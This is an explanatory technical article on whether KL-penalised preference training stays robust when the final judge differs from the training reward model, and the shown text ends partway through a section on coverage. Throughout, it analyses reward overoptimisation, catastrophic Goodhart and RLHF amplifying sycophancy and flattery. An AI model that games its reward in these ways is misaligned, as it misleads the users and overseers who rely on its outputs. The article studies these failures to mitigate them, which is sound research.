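# Can KL-regularised preference optimisation be made robust to a judge that differs from the training preference model?

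## Training preferences, evaluation judges and the KL penalty

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that comes after pretraining on large amounts of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then train the model to give more responses like the better ones. Most versions include a KL penalty, a term that increases as the model drifts from the version it started from.

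Developers use KL-regularised preference optimisation for tasks where a program cannot check the answer, such as writing a good summary. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the training signal for such tasks still comes from a reward model, which scores each response, or from a language model acting as a judge. The finished model is then judged by someone or something else, such as its users, a panel of people or another language model. Whether training against one judge can be made robust to another is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "robust" means.

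### One summariser, from comparisons to scores

A summarisation model that OpenAI built in 2020 illustrates training preferences, evaluation judges and the KL penalty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post, and fine-tuned language models to imitate those summaries. In reinforcement learning, a model treated as a distribution over responses is called a policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The fine-tuned model was the reference policy, π_ref, the fixed starting point for later training.

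Next the team hired labellers, showed them a post with two summaries, and asked which was better. The team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Comparisons like these are samples from a preference model, a function P(y ≻ y′|x) that gives the probability that response y beats response y′ for prompt x. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′.

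A full preference model needs a number for every pair of responses. The Bradley–Terry model gets by with one number per response, a reward r, and makes the preference depend only on the difference:

P(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same reward, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a useful approximation. It is only an approximation because no set of scores can represent a population that on balance prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos and colleagues therefore drop the scores and look for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats on average.

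Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model as the training judge. It was a copy of the fine-tuned summariser with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and they fitted it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the summary the labeller chose and y_l is the one the labeller rejected. The reward model then scored the summariser's outputs, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, made high-scoring summaries more likely.

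The team returned to human judges for the final assessment. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one policy's response to another's. Against the summaries written by Reddit users, the 1.3-billion-parameter model won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size with only supervised training won 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the win rate by about five percentage points.

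This is about as mild a mismatch between judges as one can find, because the labellers who scored the policy came from the same operation that had supplied the comparisons, and the reward model only had to approximate them. Even so, when the team optimised harder against an early version of the reward model, the labellers eventually judged the policy worse while its predicted score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

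### The objective and its optimum

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), in units called nats. If a policy's typical responses are ten times as probable as they were under the reference policy, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. KL-regularised preference optimisation looks for the policy that maximises

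E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

that is, expected reward minus β times the divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the summaries close to the sort that the reward model had seen in training. Not everyone uses it. Liu and colleagues set β to zero in their 2026 experiments, having seen no gain from it.

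For a fixed reward the best policy has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the objective can be rewritten in terms of π* as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π = π* is the optimum.

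Training reweights the reference policy, and β controls how sharply. Suppose the reference policy summarises a post plainly 90% of the time and in detail 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the detailed summary two points higher. With β = 1, the probability of the detailed summary rises to 45%, at a KL divergence of 0.41 nats from the reference policy. With β = 0.5, it rises to 86%, at 1.58 nats. This calculation doesn't include the evaluation judge's preferences, so with β = 0.5 the trained policy gives the detailed summary 86% of the time even if the judge dislikes detail.

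Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO still relies on the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it also leaves open whether the policy will do well under a different judge.

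### Why the two judges differ

Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem "objective mismatch", a term from model-based reinforcement learning, where the model that best predicts an environment may not lead to the best control of it. They argue that in preference training, developers fit the reward model to comparisons, optimise the policy against the reward model's score, and evaluate the result with a third set of measures, assuming without proof that all of these are correlated. One of their examples is the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program).

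Judge mismatch is a narrower notion, meaning any difference between the training judge's and the evaluation judge's preferences over the policy's possible responses. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attribute the uncertainty to comparisons that are finite, noisy and possibly biased, that mix different groups of annotators, and that may no longer apply once the model is in use. These causes need to be distinguished because more data fixes only one of them.

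**Estimation error.** Suppose labellers overall prefer summary A to summary B 55% of the time. A sample of 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five points, and roughly one such sample in seven will put B ahead. With 1,600 comparisons, that almost never happens. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "fragile consensus" for a policy that concentrates on responses with leads this small. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces the error, but slowly. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the accuracy of the Stiennon reward models by about 1.1 percentage points.

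*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two approximations in standard training. One replaces pairwise preferences with single scores, and the other generalises from finite data to responses that the policy itself generates. The second matters here because comparisons between typical outputs of the reference policy provide little evidence about odd summaries that it almost never writes, and optimising for reward may well push the trained policy towards such summaries.

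*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair of responses. After excluding ties and slight preferences, it found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most disagreements were over matters like length, format or an ambiguous request, and only a minority came from mistakes. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model answered in 356 words and another in 53, and annotators split over which answer was better. Standard Bradley–Terry reward models still favoured one response about as firmly on the contested pairs as on the agreed ones.

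Even a perfectly estimated reward would not help a judge who holds the minority preference. Suppose annotators split 60–40 in favour of the short answer, which is a reward gap of 0.41 under Bradley–Terry. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the short answer 98% of the time. A million further comparisons would estimate the 60% more precisely, but an evaluation judge from the other 40% would still get the answer they don't prefer almost every time.

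Prompts and people can both change after training, though a change of prompts is sometimes harmless. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward model on summaries of news articles, and it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). When Rafailov and colleagues moved a DPO summariser from Reddit posts to news, its win rate fell from 61% to 36%, with GPT-4 as judge. That drop is not a clean measure of decline, because the summariser was compared with different human-written summaries in each case.

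Robustness is harder to achieve when the judge represents a new population of users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two groups of users who write "I'm struggling with a loss", one wanting a reply that affirms its faith and the other a secular reply. In the paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. Collecting more comparisons in the usual way would do little about this, because people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

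The same people can also change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) asked 404 participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When shown the same pair again, participants changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time on average. Part of that is noise, which belongs under estimation error and averages out. But for the least stable participants, models fitted to earlier answers became less accurate over time at predicting later ones, which looks more like drift. Kidney allocation is very different from judging chatbot replies, so the percentages may not carry over.

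A judge can be systematically biased. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, people improved summaries by shortening them. Other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for such biases by rewriting answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as constant as possible. It then compared the verdicts of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Language-model judges picked the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

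Some of this comes from the training comparisons. In a sample of them, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it, and a reward model can learn to use formatting as a shortcut to quality. More comparisons with the same imbalance would teach the same shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues improved matters somewhat by adding pairs in which the padded or jargon-heavy answer loses, after which disagreement with people fell to 32.5%.

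The bias may equally lie with the evaluation judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained preference models on up to 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, but their agreement with subjective judgements, from people or from other models, showed no such trend. The researchers partly attribute this to their models becoming more neutral about style during training, while some of the judges had style preferences.

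### Three standards of robustness

A claim that a training method is robust to a different judge can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- *Limited harm*: under the evaluation judge, the trained policy is never much worse than the reference policy. Its win rate against the reference policy may fall below 50%, but only by a small margin.
- *Improvement*: under the evaluation judge, the trained policy is better than the reference policy, with a win rate above 50%.
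- *Near-best performance*: the trained policy comes close to the best result that any policy could achieve under the evaluation judge.

An unchanged model fully meets the limited-harm standard but fails the improvement standard. A KL penalty helps most directly with limiting harm, because a policy that stays close to the original model cannot score much worse than that model under a judge whose scores are bounded.

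In a small study by Rafailov and colleagues, different judges gave quite different results for the same summarisation policies. The judges were GPT-4 with a simple instruction, GPT-4 with an instruction that also asked which summary was more concise, and people. They first compared a PPO-trained summariser with its own supervised starting model, which won 27%, 32% and 43% of the comparisons respectively. All three judges therefore favoured the PPO model, although the human figure rests on only 122 judgements and is about one and a half standard errors below an even split. When the same judges, in the same order, compared a DPO-trained summariser with the PPO one, DPO won 47%, 54% and 58% of the time. Rewording GPT-4's instruction changed which policy won more often, apparently because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries unless the instruction mentions concision.

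An experimenter can test for improvement with a judge and responses from two policies. Showing that a policy is near-best is much harder, because the experimenter has to work out what the best policy under the evaluation judge would score, which usually means training a policy on that judge.

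## Theory: what a KL penalty guarantees under a different judge

An inequality quantifies how much a KL penalty limits harm by giving a lower bound on the second judge's average score. This bound exists even for judges the developers never consulted.

### A floor under the second judge's score

Let r be the training reward, j the evaluation judge's score, and Δ = r − j the gap between them, which is positive when the training reward is higher than the judge's score. The policy's average score under the evaluation judge is E_π[j] = E_π[r] − E_π[Δ]. An upper bound on the average gap therefore limits how far the policy's average score under the evaluation judge can fall below its average training reward.

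The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result in information theory, supplies such a limit. For any function f of the response,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)],

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. To prove it, multiply each reference probability by exp(f) and rescale so that the results add up to one. The divergence of π from this new distribution works out as KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[f] + log E_ref[exp(f)], and a KL divergence is never negative. Setting f = Δ/β and multiplying by β gives

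E_π[j] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − β · log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the objective of KL-regularised training. The third depends on the gap, on β and on the reference policy, but not on the trained policy. So for any second judge, KL-regularised training finds the policy with the highest lower bound of this form. That bound can still be low, because the third term averages exponentials, and a rare response with a large gap can dominate the average. At β = 1, a response with a gap of 7 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with no gap.

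### The penalty as an adversary

If E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] is at most 1, the third term does not lower the bound, so the second judge's average score is at least the value of the training objective. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses this condition to define the set of judges to which a regularised policy is robust. The paper covers reinforcement learning in general and mentions learning from human preferences as one application.

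Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to solving a game against an imagined adversary. The policy chooses a distribution over responses, and the adversary then changes the rewards, within the limits of the condition, to make the policy's average reward as low as possible. The solution is the policy with the highest worst-case average.

Under this condition, an adversary that cuts the reward of one response must raise the reward of others to keep the average exponential at 1. For a given policy, the most damaging cut to response y is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The adversary therefore cuts rewards most for the responses whose probability rose by the largest factor in training, and raises them for responses that became less likely. Averaged over the policy's responses, the cuts equal exactly β times the KL divergence, so the set includes a judge under which the policy scores no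 more than the floor. If the policy is optimal, this worst-case judge gives every response the same score.

A larger β adds more judges to the set, but it also lowers the value of the objective, which is the only thing guaranteed. When Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world, the most heavily regularised agent withstood the strongest adversary but had the lowest objective value. An earlier analysis by Eysenbach and Levine suggested that more regularisation might reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the use of entropy instead of a divergence from a reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, the two lead to the same optimum but give the objective different values, and the guarantee depends on the exact value.

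Later work lets the adversary change other things. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the adversary shifts the distribution of plausible rewards for each response, with a KL penalty for departing from the developer's beliefs. Rewards then fall most where the estimate is least certain. For a normally distributed estimate with variance s², the drop is s²/(2η), where η is the weight on the adversary's KL penalty. The paper notes that η and β play different roles, although it sets them equal for simplicity. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), the adversary chooses a whole reward model and is penalised if that model fits the comparisons badly.

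The KL penalty does not depend on how often labellers compared a response. Doubling a response's probability incurs the same penalty whether labellers compared it thousands of times or never saw it.

### How far the average gap can grow

Computing the floor requires the average of exp(Δ/β), which nobody can work out without the second judge's scores. A cruder bound needs only one number. Call the gap sub-Gaussian with scale σ if its extreme values under the reference policy are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, log E_ref[exp(s(Δ − E_ref[Δ]))] ≤ s²σ²/2 for every s. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality still holds with any positive number λ in place of β, and it then limits the growth of the average gap to λ · KL + σ²/(2λ). Choosing λ to make this as small as possible gives

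E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ] ≤ σ √(2 · KL(π‖π_ref)).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives bounds of this form for rewards, with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence when the tails are somewhat heavier. The bound also applies to the second judge's score itself, which cannot rise or fall by more than σ√(2 · KL), where σ is now the scale of that score.

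For a score confined to an interval, σ is at most half the interval's length. A win probability lies between 0 and 1, and the reference policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so under any judge

win rate against the reference policy ≥ 1/2 − √(KL/2).

A policy that has moved by 0.02 nats is guaranteed to win at least 40% of the time. At 0.5 nats, the guaranteed win rate is zero. Making typical responses ten times as probable takes about 2.3 nats, so the bound is informative only for very small changes.

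Within its range, this guarantee limits harm but can't ensure improvement, because it ignores the direction in which the policy has moved. A policy trained to maximise the reward gets the same bound as one trained to minimise it if both have moved equally far from the reference policy. Mroueh uses the result mainly as an upper bound on gains, which no algorithm can exceed as long as the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy. Mroueh also extends this bound to a "golden" reward that the training reward overestimates. The overestimation tightens the bound, which is consistent with the decline seen in experiments, but the tighter bound still doesn't limit losses.

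*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that keeping the policy in a smaller region around the reference model still leaves it maximising the same wrong reward inside that region. The paper favours correcting the reward instead, and cites recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty. Those runs were on reasoning tasks, however, and at least one used rule-based rewards, which leave less room for judges to differ.

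### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The two judges agree about A and B. C is a rare response that the training judge scores very highly and the second judge scores poorly, perhaps because it flatters the user and gets the facts wrong.

| Response | Reference probability | Training reward | Second judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
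| B | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | −2 |

The reference policy scores 0.60 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.58 with the second judge. To get the optimal policy, we multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale, which gives the following results.

| β | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Average training reward | Second judge's average score | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1.33 | 2.58 | −0.38 | −1.23 |
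| 2 | 8.1% | 0.126 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.011 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Lowering β from 5 to 1 leads to overoptimisation: the training reward more than triples, while the second judge's score drops from 0.59 to −0.38. A strong penalty prevents this drop. At β = 10, the floor guarantees that the second judge's score is at least 0.57. But no value of β raises that score by more than about 0.011, and the best result comes at a β of roughly 6.

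A policy that always gives A would score 1 with the second judge, and it lies only 0.51 nats from the reference policy, much closer than the optimum at β = 1. Staying close to the reference policy therefore doesn't rule out a better result. The trained policy moves towards C because the training reward favours C. A χ² penalty would penalise the increase in C's probability far more heavily, since it grows with the square of π/π_ref.

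The adversarial reading explains the floor at β = 2. The training objective is 0.812 there, and the worst judge in the set gives every response that score, lowering C from 5 and raising B from 0. The actual judge agrees with the training judge on A and B but scores C at −2 without raising any other score to compensate, so it lies outside the set. Adding 0.557 to all of its scores would bring it just inside. The guarantee for the shifted judge is 0.812, so the guarantee for the actual judge is 0.812 − 0.557 = 0.255.

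Could the floor ever certify an improvement? For large β it is approximately

E_ref[j] + (Var_ref(r) − Var_ref(Δ)) / (2β),

which exceeds the reference policy's own score only if the gap varies less than the reward does. In the example the variances are 0.485 for the gap and 0.428 for the reward, so the floor stays below 0.58. A developer who wanted to use this route to show improvement would need evidence about the gap, and the penalty supplies none.

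### When a small step helps

The second judge's score did rise slightly at β = 5 and β = 10, and a formula from research on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, explains why. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training changes the average of any bounded quantity g by exactly

Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where Cov_ref is the covariance over the reference policy's responses and Z is the constant from the formula for the optimal policy. In their main application, g records whether a response endorses the user's false belief. Taking g to be the second judge's score, and using exp(r/β) ≈ 1 + r/β for large β, gives

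E_π*[j] − E_ref[j] ≈ Cov_ref(r, j) / β.

In the three-response example, the average of r × j is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the product of the separate averages is 0.65 × 0.58 = 0.377, so the covariance is 0.123. At β = 10, the approximation predicts a gain of 0.012, while the exact gain is 0.009. At β = 100, both are about 0.0012.

A sufficiently small step therefore helps if the covariance is positive and does harm if it is negative. If the training reward for C were 10 instead of 5, the covariance would be −0.006. Training with any value of β would then make the policy worse than the reference policy.

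*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how the covariance between the training reward and true acceptability can become negative. It splits the reward into a share w of true acceptability q and a share 1 − w of a spurious component s. The covariance is then w · Var(q) + (1 − w) · Cov(s, q), which is negative if Cov(s, q) is negative enough. The paper constructs a case with two responses in which training lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward had looked predictive. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which reweights responses at inference time instead of retraining the model, allows a zero or negative weight on a badly misaligned reward. A negative weight moves the policy away from responses that score highly on that reward. Choosing the weight this way requires knowing the sign of the covariance, which can only be estimated with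 scores from the second judge.

A positive covariance doesn't stop the score from falling when the policy takes larger steps. The covariance in the example is the same at every β, yet the score has already fallen below 0.58 at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues identify the same reversal, which can happen when the penalty weakens and a few rare responses with very high rewards dominate the exponential average. They also show that the shift in a yes-or-no trait is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference policy shows the trait, and conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the reference policy is confident. That conclusion holds only when rewards are moderate. For C, p(1 − p) is only about 0.01, but at β = 1 its weight is exp(5) ≈ 148, which raises C from 1% to 42%.

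*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) contains a version of the same covariance identity. It also shows that when the penalty is strong, a policy trained on r and one trained on j differ by about Var_ref(Δ)/(2β²) nats. At β = 10 in the example, the difference is 0.0024 nats, mainly because both policies stay close to the reference policy.

A training judge may look accurate on ordinary samples even when optimising against it produces many bad outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reference policy with one good output and K bad ones, where the bad outputs have a small total probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the training judge gives bad outputs a positive reward. If ε = 1% and that reward is 1, the judge's mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is only 0.04. At β = 0.22, however,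 the KL-regularised policy that is optimal for this judge produces bad outputs about half the time.

Labelling more of the reference policy's outputs is a slow way to find such errors. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs and each label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, about 7,000 labels on reference samples would still leave at least a dozen bad outputs uncorrected, with 95% probability. Around 1,500 labels are enough to find all 100, with the same probability, if the samples come from a distribution designed to include any output the trained policy might favour. The theorem assumes that β is small enough to expose the judge's errors, and the design assumes that the true reward is not too far from the judge's.

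### Catastrophic Goodhart

The largest gap in the three-response example is 7. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens if gaps have no upper limit. They write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility (here, the second judge's score) and X is the error (here, the gap).

The guarantee depends on how quickly extreme values of the gap Δ become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. If Δ is heavy-tailed, E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] is infinite for every β, and the Donsker–Varadhan floor is minus infinity.

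Their first theorem is that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. To construct it, we pick a high threshold t and a number c. We scale up the probabilities of all outcomes with reward above t by the same factor until they total c/t, and scale down the rest slightly. The average reward rises by at least about c, because probability c/t has moved to rewards above t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so for fixed c the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

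Suppose, for instance, that the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². The average of the rewards above 1,000,000 is then 2,000,000. Moving a probability of 0.00001 into that region raises the average reward by about 20 and adds about 0.00015 nats to the KL divergence. With a threshold of a billion and a probability of 0.0000001, the average reward rises by about 200 and the KL divergence by only 0.0000024 nats. Repeating this with higher thresholds and smaller probabilities raises the average reward without limit while the added divergence shrinks towards zero. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any β, and the constant Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite.

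Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, which write one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. They build a token-by-token policy that reproduces the reweighted distribution over whole responses.

The effect on true utility, V, depends on V's own tails. If V is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The policy's reward is then enormous, but the policy is no more useful than before. This is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It fails the standard of improvement completely, but under the standard of limited harm it is not a large loss. Large losses become possible if the second judge's low scores are also heavy-tailed, because the same construction can then push that judge's average score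 far down while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

Training may never find such a policy. In the illustration, the reference policy writes a response with a reward above a million about once in a trillion samples, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would probably never encounter one. If it did, a reward that large would be easy to spot in the logs. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that reward and divergence may well grow together, in which case utility could grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target, where they think utility is likely to end up near the reference policy's level.

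### Light tails and independent errors

Under the corresponding theorem for light tails, the average true utility of the KL optimum grows without bound as β goes to zero, provided that V and X are light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit. If V and X are independent standard normals, for example, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5 the reward rises by 4, and half of that increase is true utility.

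Independence means that the size of the error gives no information about the quality of the response, which the paper acknowledges is probably false in practice. The assumption is also hard to weaken. In the paper's counterexample, the true utility V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of V, but only middling responses have any error. As one selects for higher scores, almost all the selected responses are middling ones with large positive errors, so their true utility stays bounded. The three-response example breaks independence more directly, because the only response with an error is also the worst one.

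Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier and tails heavier than a normal distribution's. On more realistic inputs, 16,000 short sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal.

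Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama assigns it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas catastrophic Goodhart involves a large gain in reward from a small divergence.

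The evidence is reassuring for these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward does not strictly imply a light-tailed error. It also does not explain why earlier experiments found overoptimisation, which the light-tail theorem rules out when error is independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think error and utility are probably dependent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of preference training so far.

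Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. Before training, they deliberately made the reward tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This makes extreme rewards far more influential but leaves the order of any two responses unchanged, so a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs, a usual measure of its quality, carries no information about its tails. With the KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties, which weight large ratios π/π_ref more heavily, it rose and levelled off. The team says that open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar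 prompts, so the experiment tests the mechanism and not how common it is.

### Why bounded rewards are not enough

Catastrophic Goodhart is easy to prevent in theory. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, moving a probability of 0.00001 can raise the average reward by at most 0.00001, and a small divergence allows only a small gain. Win probabilities are already bounded this way. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards, but caution that clipping may itself distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

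Bounding the reward does not prevent the failure in the three-response example, where every score already lies between −2 and 5. The failure comes from reward differences that are large relative to β. Even if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise the odds of one response over another by a factor of up to exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

We can check this by replacing each training reward with the Bradley–Terry probability of beating a random response from the reference policy. The rewards for A, B and C are then 0.585, 0.356 and 0.982. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces C 45% of the time and scores −0.39 with the second judge, almost the same as with the original rewards at β = 1.

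### Reward shift and clipped penalties

So far the training reward has been fixed and the KL divergence exact, but in practice developers estimate both. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low test error in the reward model guarantees low regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable result. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist with the kind of regularisation used in preference training.

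Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out how the separate errors add up. They assume that the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1. They also include a common shortcut: developers estimate the KL penalty from the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) of each sampled response, and clip it to lie between −τ and τ so that a few extreme samples don't destabilise training. Their theorem bounds the difference between the objective as measured, on n prompts with K responses each, and the objective under the true reward with the exact penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

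- *Sampling error*: (1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)))
- *Reward shift*: √(1 + χ²) · √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from that distribution
- *Clipping error*: β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio

Using more prompts and responses reduces the sampling error but not the other two terms. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.067 on the 0-to-1 scale.

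The reward-shift term is the one that concerns a second judge. It separates the reward model's average error from a factor that measures how much the policy magnifies that error by producing responses that were rare in the training data. The inequality behind it also holds for the three-response example, although the scores there go beyond the 0-to-1 range. Under the reference policy, the root-mean-square gap is 0.7. At β = 2 the factor is 1.25, which limits the average gap to 0.87, and the actual gap is 0.57. At β = 1 the factor is 4.28, the limit is 3.00, and the actual gap is 2.96. The bound is nearly exact at β = 1 because almost all of the magnification falls on C, the response with the error.

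Tang and colleagues show that the factor is at most the product of two others, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the responses. This helps with diagnosis because a KL penalty can limit only the second. Even if the policy were identical to the reference policy, the reward model would still have been trained on other people's prompts.

A low clipping threshold τ reduces sampling noise but changes what the training optimises. Tang and colleagues find the threshold that minimises their bound, which in the case with 10,000 prompts would clip the most extreme 4.4% of log-ratios. With more samples, the best threshold rises and fewer responses reach it.

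The clipped responses include the ones that matter most for a second judge. At β = 1, the optimal policy in the example makes C 42 times as likely as before, a log-ratio of 3.7. If τ were 2, a sample of C would receive the same penalty as a response that had become only 7.4 times as likely, and making C even more likely would not increase the penalty per sample.

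## Theory: stronger penalties and cautious reward estimates

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the increase in a response's probability. In the three-response example, the optimal policy at β = 1 makes C 42 times as likely as before, yet the divergence is only 1.33 nats. Several proposals replace the KL penalty with one that grows faster, or lower the reward where its estimate is weakest. Most of their proofs deal with estimation error and assume that the two judges would agree if the developer had enough comparisons.

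### Coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimisation comes from missing information or from poor use of it. If the comparisons don't contain enough information to tell good responses from bad ones, no algorithm can help without collecting more. They argue that existing algorithms also waste the information they have, and that the KL penalty causes this.

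Their argument relies on coverage, which measures how well responses drawn from the reference policy represent those of another policy π:

coverage(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

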